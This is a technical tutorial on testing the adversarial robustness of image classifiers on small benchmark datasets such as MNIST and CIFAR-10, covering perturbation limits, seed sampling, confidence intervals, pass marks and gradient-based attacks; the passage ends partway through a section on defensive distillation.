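# Testing the robustness of neural networks on small benchmark datasets before deployment

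## What a robustness test looks for, and why small datasets are used

Testing a neural network's robustness means searching for inputs on which small or ordinary changes make its output wrong. Testers do this before deployment because the usual quality measure is accuracy on examples held back from training, which covers only those examples. Researchers developed many of the methods on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. They did much of this work on a few small public datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs).

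### From pixels to class scores

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so 3,072 in all. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, the class score, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. A formula called softmax converts the scores $f_1, \dots, f_k$ for an image $x$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

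$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The formula does not guarantee that predictions with $p_i = 0.99$ are correct 99% of the time, although people often read $p_i$ as the network's confidence in class $i$. Training adjusts the weights step by step so that the correct class gets a higher $p$ on the training images.

Each image can be treated as a point in the input space, which has one axis per number in the image. The network divides this space into regions, one or more for each predicted class, and the regions meet at the decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ as the set of points where the two scores are equal, $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$. Where those two scores are also the highest, crossing the boundary changes the predicted class, even if no person could tell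 the images on either side apart.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, it depends on the network's output at 10,000 points in a 3,072-dimensional space. A network could have 100% clean accuracy even if its decision boundary passed very close to every one of those points. To find out how close the boundary is, a tester needs a way to measure distance between images.

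### Perturbations and how to measure them

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change its correct label, such as blur, rotation or a pattern of pixel changes too faint to notice. Testers mostly use two distances to measure pixel changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

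Changing a three-pixel image from (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) to (0.23, 0.46, 0.90) alters the pixel values by 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The L∞ distance is 0.04 and the L2 distance is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05$. If all three pixels change by 0.04, the L∞ distance is still 0.04 but the L2 distance rises to about 0.07. If only one pixel changes, by 0.05, both distances are 0.05. So a test that allows an L∞ distance of up to 0.04 includes the change to all three pixels and excludes the change to one, while a test that allows an L2 distance of up to 0.05 does the reverse.

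The gap between the L∞ and L2 distances widens with the number of pixels. Changing all 784 values of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. The perturbation limit, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation a test allows, and it is meaningful only if the tester specifies which distance it refers to.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within the limit, so that the network misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) stresses that the change is a worst case rather than a random one, and that the network gives the wrong output with high confidence. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations.

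Clean and robust accuracy can be very far apart. Paiton and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 95.25%. Its accuracy fell to 51.43% with perturbations of L2 length 0.1, to 1.91% at 0.25, and to zero at 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a perturbation of length 0.25 changes each value by about 0.0045, roughly one step on the 256-step brightness scale of ordinary image files. A second network of the same design had undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 90.83%, but its accuracy at length 0.5 was 65.4%. The sample was small, at 100 test images that both networks classified correctly. The figures also come from a search that can miss failures, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

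### The discovery of adversarial examples

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested small networks for MNIST; AlexNet, a classifier for ImageNet photographs; and QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained without labels on about 10 million YouTube images. Starting from a correctly classified image, they used an optimiser to look for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate one. They still found, for every network and every image they tried, a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

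Their MNIST measurements show that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, because the less accurate of two classifiers was harder to break. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 distance divided by 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784). A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each got only 1.64% of test images wrong, but an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. A linear classifier, deliberately handicapped with a heavy penalty on large weights, got 20% of test images wrong and needed a distortion of 0.14.

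Random noise caused far fewer errors. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change than the adversarial one, caused no errors in the two-layer network, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to the networks being too close to linear, and a simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels with weights of equal size. If every pixel changes slightly in the direction that raises the score, the total effect is 784 times that of a single pixel. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is only about 28 times that of a single pixel. The deliberate change therefore has about 28 times the effect of a random change of the same size.

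Some adversarial images also fooled networks trained separately on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial test images made for a network from one half raised the error of a same-sized network from the other half to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same strength. When they scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally strong noise.

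They could not say how much of the space around an image the network misclassifies. They guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability that lie near virtually every test image but that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Paiton and colleagues dispute that the failures are isolated. Around each of their 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found 50 directions, all at right angles to one another, in which the decision boundary was close. When they sampled directions in between, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, so the failures form a region rather than scattered points. Random noise can still be harmless, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions has on average only 50/3,072, or 1.6%, of its squared length within any given set of 50 dimensions.

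A fragile region is a part of the input space in which a network's predictions are often wrong or change under small perturbations. We need this broader term because an adversarial example is a single point, which does not by itself show how large the region around it is.

### The datasets

Five collections recur in this work.

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Training images | Test images |
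|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28×28, greyscale | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | fashion products, 10 classes | 28×28, greyscale | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | house-number digits from street photographs, 10 classes | 32×32, colour | 73,257, plus 531,131 easier ones | 26,032 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32×32, colour | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes | 15×15 to 250×250, colour | about 39,200 | 12,630 |

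MNIST dates from the early 1990s and combines digits written by US Census Bureau employees and by high-school students. Systems trained on the employees' digits had error rates below 1% on those digits and around 10% on the students'. MNIST's makers mixed the two sources in both the training and the test set. Fashion-MNIST followed in 2017 as a harder replacement, when the best accuracy on MNIST had passed 99.7%. It has the same format, so a tester can swap it in easily.

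Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011). The digits are mostly printed and meant to be legible, but their typefaces vary and the photographs can be blurred or oddly lit. Netzer and colleagues put human accuracy at 98.0%. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes that do not overlap: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Pickup trucks belong to neither "automobile" nor "truck". The images are a labelled subset of Tiny Images, a larger collection that the UCI Machine Learning Repository now describes as retracted because pictures gathered from the web may contain sensitive information.

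GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, is the closest of the five to a working product. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues cut its images from about ten hours of daytime video they recorded on German roads in 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*). A car passing a sign films it many times, and they kept 30 images per physical sign, all in the same part of the split. The 12,630 test images therefore show only 421 different signs, and 30 failures may all come from one difficult sign. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the data, lists image sizes from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, so a network with a fixed input size needs them resized first, and an ε measured after resizing refers to the resized image.

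### Why testers work on small images

The first reason to use small datasets is computation, since a robustness test runs the network many times per image. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a testing method and, as a reference for the method's estimates, an exhaustive baseline that applies every perturbation setting to every image in the evaluation set. The MNIST part of the experiment covers changes in brightness, zoom, motion blur and shear. Ten strengths for each of four such changes would give 10,000 combinations, and applying them all to 10,000 test images would take 100 million runs of the network. That is realistic for a small digit classifier but requires a very large amount of computation for a large model.

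Runs that take little compute are also easier to repeat. Training and many searches involve chance, so one trained network and one search may give an unrepresentative result. Paiton and colleagues repeated their measurements of the boundary's curvature with different random seeds on two datasets and got consistent values. People tend to skip this check when each network takes weeks to train.

Public datasets also let testers compare their results with published ones. Stallkamp and colleagues recount that before GTSRB existed, one group reported up to 95% accuracy on 98 images of British signs and another reported 95.5% on about 36,000 images of Spanish signs. Most such data were private, and nobody could tell which system was better. With a public test set, a tester can also check a new tool on networks whose weaknesses are already known.

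The last reason for using small datasets is that they can be handled by small networks, on which a verifier has some chance of finishing. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the limit. The two-layer MNIST network that Szegedy and colleagues fooled has about 89,000 weights, while QuocNet has roughly a billion parameters. Paiton and colleagues call an exact search for the nearest boundary infeasible for deep networks. None of the reasons for using small datasets shows whether findings on such small pictures hold for a system in real use.

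### Four questions for a test

A robustness test checks whether a failure exists near a given image. An attack, an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example, can confirm this by finding a single example. If it finds none, a failure may still exist, because the search may have been too weak. Ruling out a failure requires a proof. Because attacks can miss failures, they give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

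Some tests measure the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example instead of checking robustness at one fixed ε. The critical ε is the largest perturbation limit at which a given image is still certain to be classified correctly. An adversarial example at distance 0.3 shows that the critical ε is below 0.3, possibly far below. Averages such as the 0.058 for the two-layer MNIST network are estimates of this kind, and they don't show how much the critical ε varies between images.

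**How common are failures there?** The failure share is the proportion of perturbed versions of an input, drawn from a stated distribution, that the network gets wrong. It depends heavily on the distribution. The same two-layer network had an adversarial example near every image but a failure share of zero under moderate Gaussian noise. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) defines a measure using Gaussian noise with a chosen standard deviation σ and significance level, and uses it to rank networks for five datasets. The MNIST network came last, behind four trained on health data. This ranking does not establish that digit recognition is especially fragile, because noise with a given σ has a typical L2 length of σ times the square root of the number of inputs, and so moves a 784-value image much further than a short row in a table.

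A robustness test checks which kinds of image account for most of a model's failures, because an average over the test set can hide their concentration in one class, size or lighting condition. Netzer and colleagues took SVHN digits that their best model had misread, sorted them by height in the original photograph and tried to read them themselves. They correctly read 82% of the digits up to 25 pixels tall and all of those above 75 pixels. Some of the small digits were close to unreadable for anyone, but the errors on tall digits were clearly due to the model.

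## Setting up the test

A claim that a network is robust can be checked only if it specifies which changes to the input the network should withstand and how large they may be. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this specification a threat model, which includes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Testers concerned with accidents rather than attackers also need to write down the type and size of these changes before testing begins.

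### The network and the tester's access

A test result applies only to one set of weights and the steps that prepare an image for the network, so naming the dataset and the general design is not enough. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a ResNet-18, part of a common family of image networks, with a clean accuracy of 95.54% on CIFAR-10. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a ResNet-20 from the same family with a clean accuracy of 80.30%.

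The preparation steps affect what ε means. Many programs subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before passing the image to the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an ε of 0.031 applied after this step allows a change of only 0.0078 on the original 0-to-1 scale, or two grey levels out of 255 instead of eight.

The tester should also record whether the network always gives the same output for the same image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy. The ranking includes only networks whose output does not vary, partly because robust accuracy needs a different definition when the predicted class changes from run to run.

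With white-box access, the tester has the weights and can compute how each pixel affects the class scores. With black-box access, the tester can only send in images and read the outputs, which may be probabilities or just a label. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests even where attackers will have less access, because a design rarely stays secret and because robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones. The reverse does not hold. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. If a supplier offers only black-box access, the test is still useful, but a low failure count is weaker evidence of robustness.

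### Which changes and which errors count

The type of perturbation should depend on the concern that motivates the test. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), writing about machinery safety in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, test with random noise because they want a probability of failure. They leave out adversarial examples, which they treat as mainly a security concern. Carlini and colleagues point out that random testing rarely finds rare failures, which is a reason to search for the worst case even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

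A result holds only for the changes the tester specified. A network tested up to an L2 distance of 0.5 may still fail under a slight rotation, which moves strokes and edges, changing many pixels by a lot. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small L∞ and L2 changes necessary but not sufficient.

The tester must also decide which errors count. Usually, any misclassification counts as a failure. But Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless.

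### The customary limits in grey levels

Three limits on the size of a perturbation are the most common in published work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained and tested networks with an L∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10. The first is on a 0-to-1 scale and the second on a 0-to-255 scale, so 0.3 is about 76 grey levels and 8 is 8/255, or 0.031. Croce and colleagues used limits of L∞ 8/255 and L2 0.5 for their CIFAR-10 rankings. They took these values from earlier literature, reasoning that an ordinary image should keep its true label under any change of that size.

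An L2 limit has no single equivalent in grey levels. An L2 change of 0.5 moves each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 levels if it is spread evenly, or moves one value by about 127 levels if it is concentrated there. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 limit of 0.5.

MNIST tolerates a far larger L∞ limit because its digits are nearly white strokes on a nearly black background. A change of 76 levels leaves a black pixel no brighter than 76 and a white one no darker than 178, so a cut-off halfway between black and white recovers the digit. Photographs lack this margin. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry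 and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7.

These limits have lasted largely because they make results comparable. Croce and colleagues describe how it became common practice to try new attacks on the networks that Mądry and colleagues had released. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still takes the same limits from RobustBench, with 98 networks listed at L∞ 8/255 and 20 at L2 0.5. A tester should use the same ε to compare a network with these, but needs an ε based on the product to find out whether the product will work. For example, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which concerns attacks on voting systems, treats changes below 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen and changes of 16/255 as unnoticeable in print.

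Accuracy at a single limit can also mislead. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 remained robust up to that value, but its accuracy fell sharply just above it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) therefore recommends plotting robust accuracy against ε over a wide range. Such a curve also exposes faulty attacks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, one attack reduced a network's accuracy to zero at 64/255, but the measured accuracy at 255/255 was 45.3%. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so the attack must have missed failures at 255/255. The tester can publish the whole curve and still state in advance which ε will decide the verdict.

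### How far apart the classes are

If two images with different labels lay within ε of each other, no classifier could be robust and correct on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens. They measured the L∞ distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distances were as follows, with grey levels in brackets.

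| Dataset | ε in their experiments | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 (about 25) | 0.737 (188) | 0.812 (207) | 0.368 (94) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8) | 0.212 (54) | 0.220 (56) | 0.106 (27) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8) | 0.094 (24) | 0.110 (28) | 0.047 (12) |

The SVHN figures leave out three training images, among them a picture that appears twice with conflicting labels.

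The last column matters because of a short geometric argument. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, an image changed by less than r is still closer to the original than to any image of another class. A classifier that stores all the original images and returns the label of the nearest one will therefore be right. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this, and conclude that robust networks lose clean accuracy because of current training methods, not because the loss is inevitable. On MNIST, half the smallest distance is 0.368, so the argument covers changes up to the customary limit of 0.3 as well as the 0.1 that they used.

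The measurements thus answer one objection to the customary limits, that they are impossible to meet. They are much weaker evidence that a limit is suitable. The stored-image classifier is certain to work only on altered versions of images it has stored, but a network in use has to classify new images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that on MNIST, a classifier that returned the label of the nearest training image by L∞ distance got only 21.08% of unaltered test images right. Even an image that is far from every other class can be farther still from the training images of its own class.

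L∞ distances between photographs are also large for the trivial reason, mentioned by Siedel and colleagues, that one strongly differing value among 3,072 is enough. Yang and colleagues note that they measured samples, so closer pairs may exist outside the dataset. The distance between two dataset images also doesn't show that a person would still recognise everything in between, so label preservation needs a separate check.

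In practice, the accuracy of networks under attack is far below what is theoretically possible. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, no CIFAR-10 network exceeded 52.32% accuracy under a ten-step attack with a perturbation size of 0.031. The best network in Bunzel's 2026 collection reaches 75.28% at a perturbation size of 8/255, under a stronger set of attacks.

Siedel and colleagues limit the random noise in their test to half the distance between classes, which is 27/255 on CIFAR-10. They subtract clean accuracy from accuracy under the noise and divide by clean accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 81% gives −0.1. They interpret this as avoidable loss because the classes do not overlap at that noise level. The test is a reasonable way to compare classifiers on one dataset when nobody knows how noisy the real inputs will be, but it does not estimate that noise.

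### Choosing the seed images

The simplest choice is to draw seed images uniformly at random from the test set. The share that fails is then an unbiased estimate of the share that would fail if the tester attacked every image. The tester has to state whether the count includes images that the network already misclassifies without an attack. If a network has a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack breaks 40% of the correctly classified seeds, 60% of those seeds survive, but the robust accuracy is 54% because the misclassified images count as failures.

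A balanced draw takes the same number of seeds from each class. Yang and colleagues warn that accuracy added up over all classes can conceal a rare class that the network handles badly, and a random draw may contain only a handful of its images. On a dataset with unequal classes, such as GTSRB, the plain average over a balanced draw is no longer the failure rate for the test set. To recover that rate, the tester multiplies each class's failure rate by its share of the test set and adds the results. (Weighting classes by how often they will occur in use is a separate step.)

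Test prioritisation ranks the images so that likely failures come first. One common signal is the margin, which is the highest predicted probability minus the second highest. Liu and colleagues treat a small margin as a sign that an image lies near the decision boundary, where a small perturbation is more likely to change the prediction. They combine the margin with instability, which they measure as the average difference between the final network's class probabilities for an image and those of 30 copies saved at different points in training. Unstable images with small margins come first. They report gains of 4.9% to 20.6% over competing methods in a score for early discovery that covers the first 500 inputs. The method needs the saved copies, so a tester who received only the finished network cannot use it.

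Li and colleagues instead compare each input with the training images, using the numbers in the network's next-to-last layer. Their ranking favours inputs that resemble a rival class almost as much as the predicted one, and inputs that resemble few training images of the predicted class. They compared it with 22 other rankings by a score called APFD:

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{TF_1 + \dots + TF_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

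Here $N$ is the number of inputs, $M$ is the number the network gets wrong, and $TF_i$ is the position of the $i$-th wrong input in the ranking. With ten inputs and two errors, a ranking that puts the errors first scores 0.90, one that puts them last scores 0.10, and a random order averages 0.50.

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, ranking by margin scored 0.772 and the new method scored 0.788. Ranking inputs by how many new internal units they activate scored 0.500, no better than chance. When half the candidates were images altered by attacks, the new method fell to 0.556 and margin fell to 0.498, also chance level. Part of the fall occurs because the best possible score, $1 - M/(2N)$ for $M$ errors among $N$ inputs, drops as errors become more common. It is only 0.70 if 60% of the inputs are errors, but that alone would not reduce margin to chance. Attacks often produce confident errors, which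 a ranking based on low confidence places late.

Both groups scored their rankings on inputs that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Attacks usually start from correctly classified images, so these scores do not measure how well a ranking finds seeds with an adversarial example nearby. The reasoning about small margins makes it plausible that a ranking would help find such seeds.

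Even a good ranking cannot supply the failure rate. Suppose an attack would succeed on 430 of 10,000 test images, or 4.3%, and a good ranking places 200 of these among the first 1,000. A tester who attacks those 1,000 images finds 200 failures, compared with about 43 in a random draw of 1,000. The resulting 20% failure rate does not estimate the overall rate and cannot be corrected to do so, because images below position 1,000 had no chance of selection. Li and colleagues also separate finding failures from estimating their rate. They excluded a method called CES from their comparison because it estimates overall accuracy from a representative sample instead of exposing errors early. A tester with a fixed budget can use part of it on a random draw to estimate the rate and the rest on top-ranked images to collect failures for study, reporting the two counts separately.

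### How many seeds

Suppose an attack succeeds on 43 of 1,000 randomly drawn seeds. The observed rate is $\hat p = 0.043$, but another draw would give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, takes this into account:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $z = 1.96$, the value for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 3.2% to 5.7%. Four failures in 100 seeds would give 1.6% to 9.8%, and 430 in 10,000 would give 3.9% to 4.7%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many seeds. A balanced draw of 1,000 seeds split evenly over ten classes leaves 100 per class, too few to tell a class with a 3% failure rate from one with 8%.

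If a test shows no failures in 1,000 seeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With a true rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.003$. When no failures are seen, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of seeds, which gives 1% for 300 seeds.

These intervals account only for random error from sampling the seeds, not for failures that this particular attack may have missed. They also assume that the seeds are independent. In GTSRB, about 30 test images show each physical sign, so the images are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Drawing one image per sign avoids this problem but limits the sample to 421 images.

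### Fixing the pass mark before the results

A pass mark has to be defined on either the observed failure rate or the upper end of its confidence interval. With a mark of "below 5%", 43 failures in 1,000 would pass on the observed rate but fail on the upper end, where at most 36 failures would pass. The mark should also include a minimum clean accuracy, because training for robustness usually lowers it. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 networks at L∞ 8/255 averaged 7.6 percentage points lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

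Published results show whether a required accuracy is achievable. The 98 networks in that group have a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%, and a requirement of 95% at 8/255 would reject all of them. A tester who knows this before the test may reconsider whether the product needs robustness at that limit. That decision would be much harder to trust if it were made after the product had failed.

With a pass mark of 50%, the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues tested passes at an L2 limit of 0.1 and fails at 0.25, so a tester who picks the limit, ε, after seeing both results can choose the verdict. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes choosing limits after seeing results. It tried several during development and reported results at L2 0.25 and L∞ 0.375/255 (less than half a grey level) because the networks still differed enough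 at those values to compare. That reason is sound in a study of how to compare networks, but not in a decision about deployment, where the limit must reflect the changes that the system has to withstand.

Drawing new seeds until the network passes does the same damage, even if ε stays fixed. A network with a true failure rate of 6% has about a 10% chance of passing by luck if the rule allows up to 50 failures in 1,000 random seeds. A tester who draws new seeds after each failed attempt, for up to ten attempts, has about a 65% chance of passing it. Each test would look correct on its own, but the published interval for the successful draw would be too optimistic.

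Testers sometimes need to see results before they can choose a sensible limit. They can run a pilot on images set aside for it, use the results to choose ε and the pass mark, and then record both, along with the exact weights, the list of seed images and the attack settings. They then run the test on seed images that were not used in the pilot. If they later have reason to change the limit, they need to test the new one on a fresh draw of seed images, and the report should give the original result alongside the new one.

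## Searching for a failure near a given image

Once the tester has chosen a limit and a set of seed images, an attack searches the allowed changes to each seed for one that makes the network misclassify it. Random guessing rarely finds one, because most of the effect of a random perturbation cancels out. A tester with white-box access can do much better by computing whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

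### One step along the gradient

The gradient of a quantity with respect to an image has one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the quantity rises as that pixel gets brighter. Attacks usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class $y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows as $p_y$ falls. An attack changes the pixels to raise the loss that training lowers by changing the weights.

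The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with their linear explanation of adversarial examples, moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The attack then clips any value outside the valid pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The attack needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

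A linear classifier with two classes and 784-pixel inputs shows why this works. Its score margin is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. Suppose the margin is 0.5 for one image and each pixel's weight in the margin is either +0.02 or −0.02. The worst L∞ change of size ε darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by ε. This lowers the margin by 784 × 0.02 × ε = 15.68ε, so the label flips at an ε of about 0.032, or about eight grey levels.

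The calculation ignores the limits on pixel values. If 300 of the pixels are already black and the attack would have to darken them, only the other 484 can contribute. They lower the margin by 9.68ε, so the flip requires an ε of about 0.052.

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst L∞ change exactly. The linear explanation of adversarial examples, which *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described as generally accepted, mainly assumes that a deep network also behaves linearly between an image and its FGSM version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two images lie in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. A gradient computed at the original image can therefore be inaccurate by the time the change reaches ε.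 FGSM still found many failures. Goodfellow and colleagues report that a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of their FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an L∞ limit, step $k$ with step size η is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y))\right)$$

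where $P$, the projection, returns the nearest allowed image. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and η is 0.01. Three upward steps take the pixel to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection puts it back to 0.53. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel moves down again, a correction that FGSM cannot make. For an L2 limit, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation instead, so with a limit of 0.5 it multiplies a change of length 0.6 by 0.5/0.6.

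PGD can still end at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though a failure exists elsewhere within the limit. Testers therefore often repeat the search from several random allowed images, and these repeat runs are called restarts. A seed counts as a failure if any run succeeds, so extra restarts can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

### Minimum-distance attacks and query-only search

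A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that causes a failure, whereas PGD looks for any failure within a fixed ε. One approach treats the boundary between the correct class and another class as flat near the current image, moves towards the nearest point on it, and repeats. In the 784-pixel example the boundary is flat, so one move is enough. The L2 distance is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.5/0.56, or about 0.89.

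The distance found for each image is an upper bound on that image's critical ε. The share of seeds whose distance exceeds a given ε is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy at that ε, and one set of searches gives this bound for every ε.

A tester with black-box access cannot compute gradients directly. Square Attack, a widely used query-only method, changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the returned scores move closer to an error. Suppose a simpler search on the linear classifier starts by moving every pixel by 0.04 in a random direction. It then reverses the direction of one randomly chosen pixel's change per query and keeps the reversal if the margin falls. This search needs about 1,250 queries on average to flip the label, whereas FGSM needs one gradient. But a query-only search still works when the gradient is useless.

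### How a gradient can hide a failure

Now multiply both of the linear classifier's scores by 1,000. The higher score is still the higher one for every possible image, so the decision boundary and all the adversarial examples stay where they were. The margin for the original image is now 500. For two classes with margin $m$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x m$$

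Before the multiplication, $p_y$ is 0.62 and the factor $1 - p_y$ is 0.38. Afterwards, the factor is about $e^{-500}$, or $7 \times 10^{-218}$. Neural network programs usually store numbers in 32 bits, and the smallest positive number in that format is about $10^{-45}$. The computer therefore rounds every entry of the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM and PGD return the image unchanged.

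At an ε of 0.04, the worst allowed change would bring the margin down to about −127, so an adversarial example exists. The attack on the cross-entropy loss does not find it, and the tester records the image as safe. Random restarts do not help, because a random start within this limit typically shifts the margin by about 13, and the gradient stays at zero until the margin falls to roughly 100. If the tester attacks the margin instead, every entry of the gradient is +20 or −20, and a single step flips the label.

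Gradient masking is a property of a network that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. It can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports zero gradients in two of its network designs for classifying marks on ballots. After training, the models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The study traced the problem to the limits of the number format and overcame it with a modified loss function.

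*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while a margin-based attack reduced it to 41.16%. Almost every entry of the network's cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack was enough to give a much more accurate result.

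### The defences of 2016 and 2018

Defensive distillation, an early defence, created much the same problem through its training procedure. The defender trains one network and uses its output probabilities as labels for a second. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes temperature, a number $T$ by which the softmax divides all scores. The defender trains both networks at a high $T$, then sets it back to 1 for use. If $T$ was 100 during training, the second network learned to produce scores large enough to give the intended probabilities after division by 100. With $T$ at 1, the scores are no longer reduced, so the effect is like multiplying an ordinary network's scores by 100.

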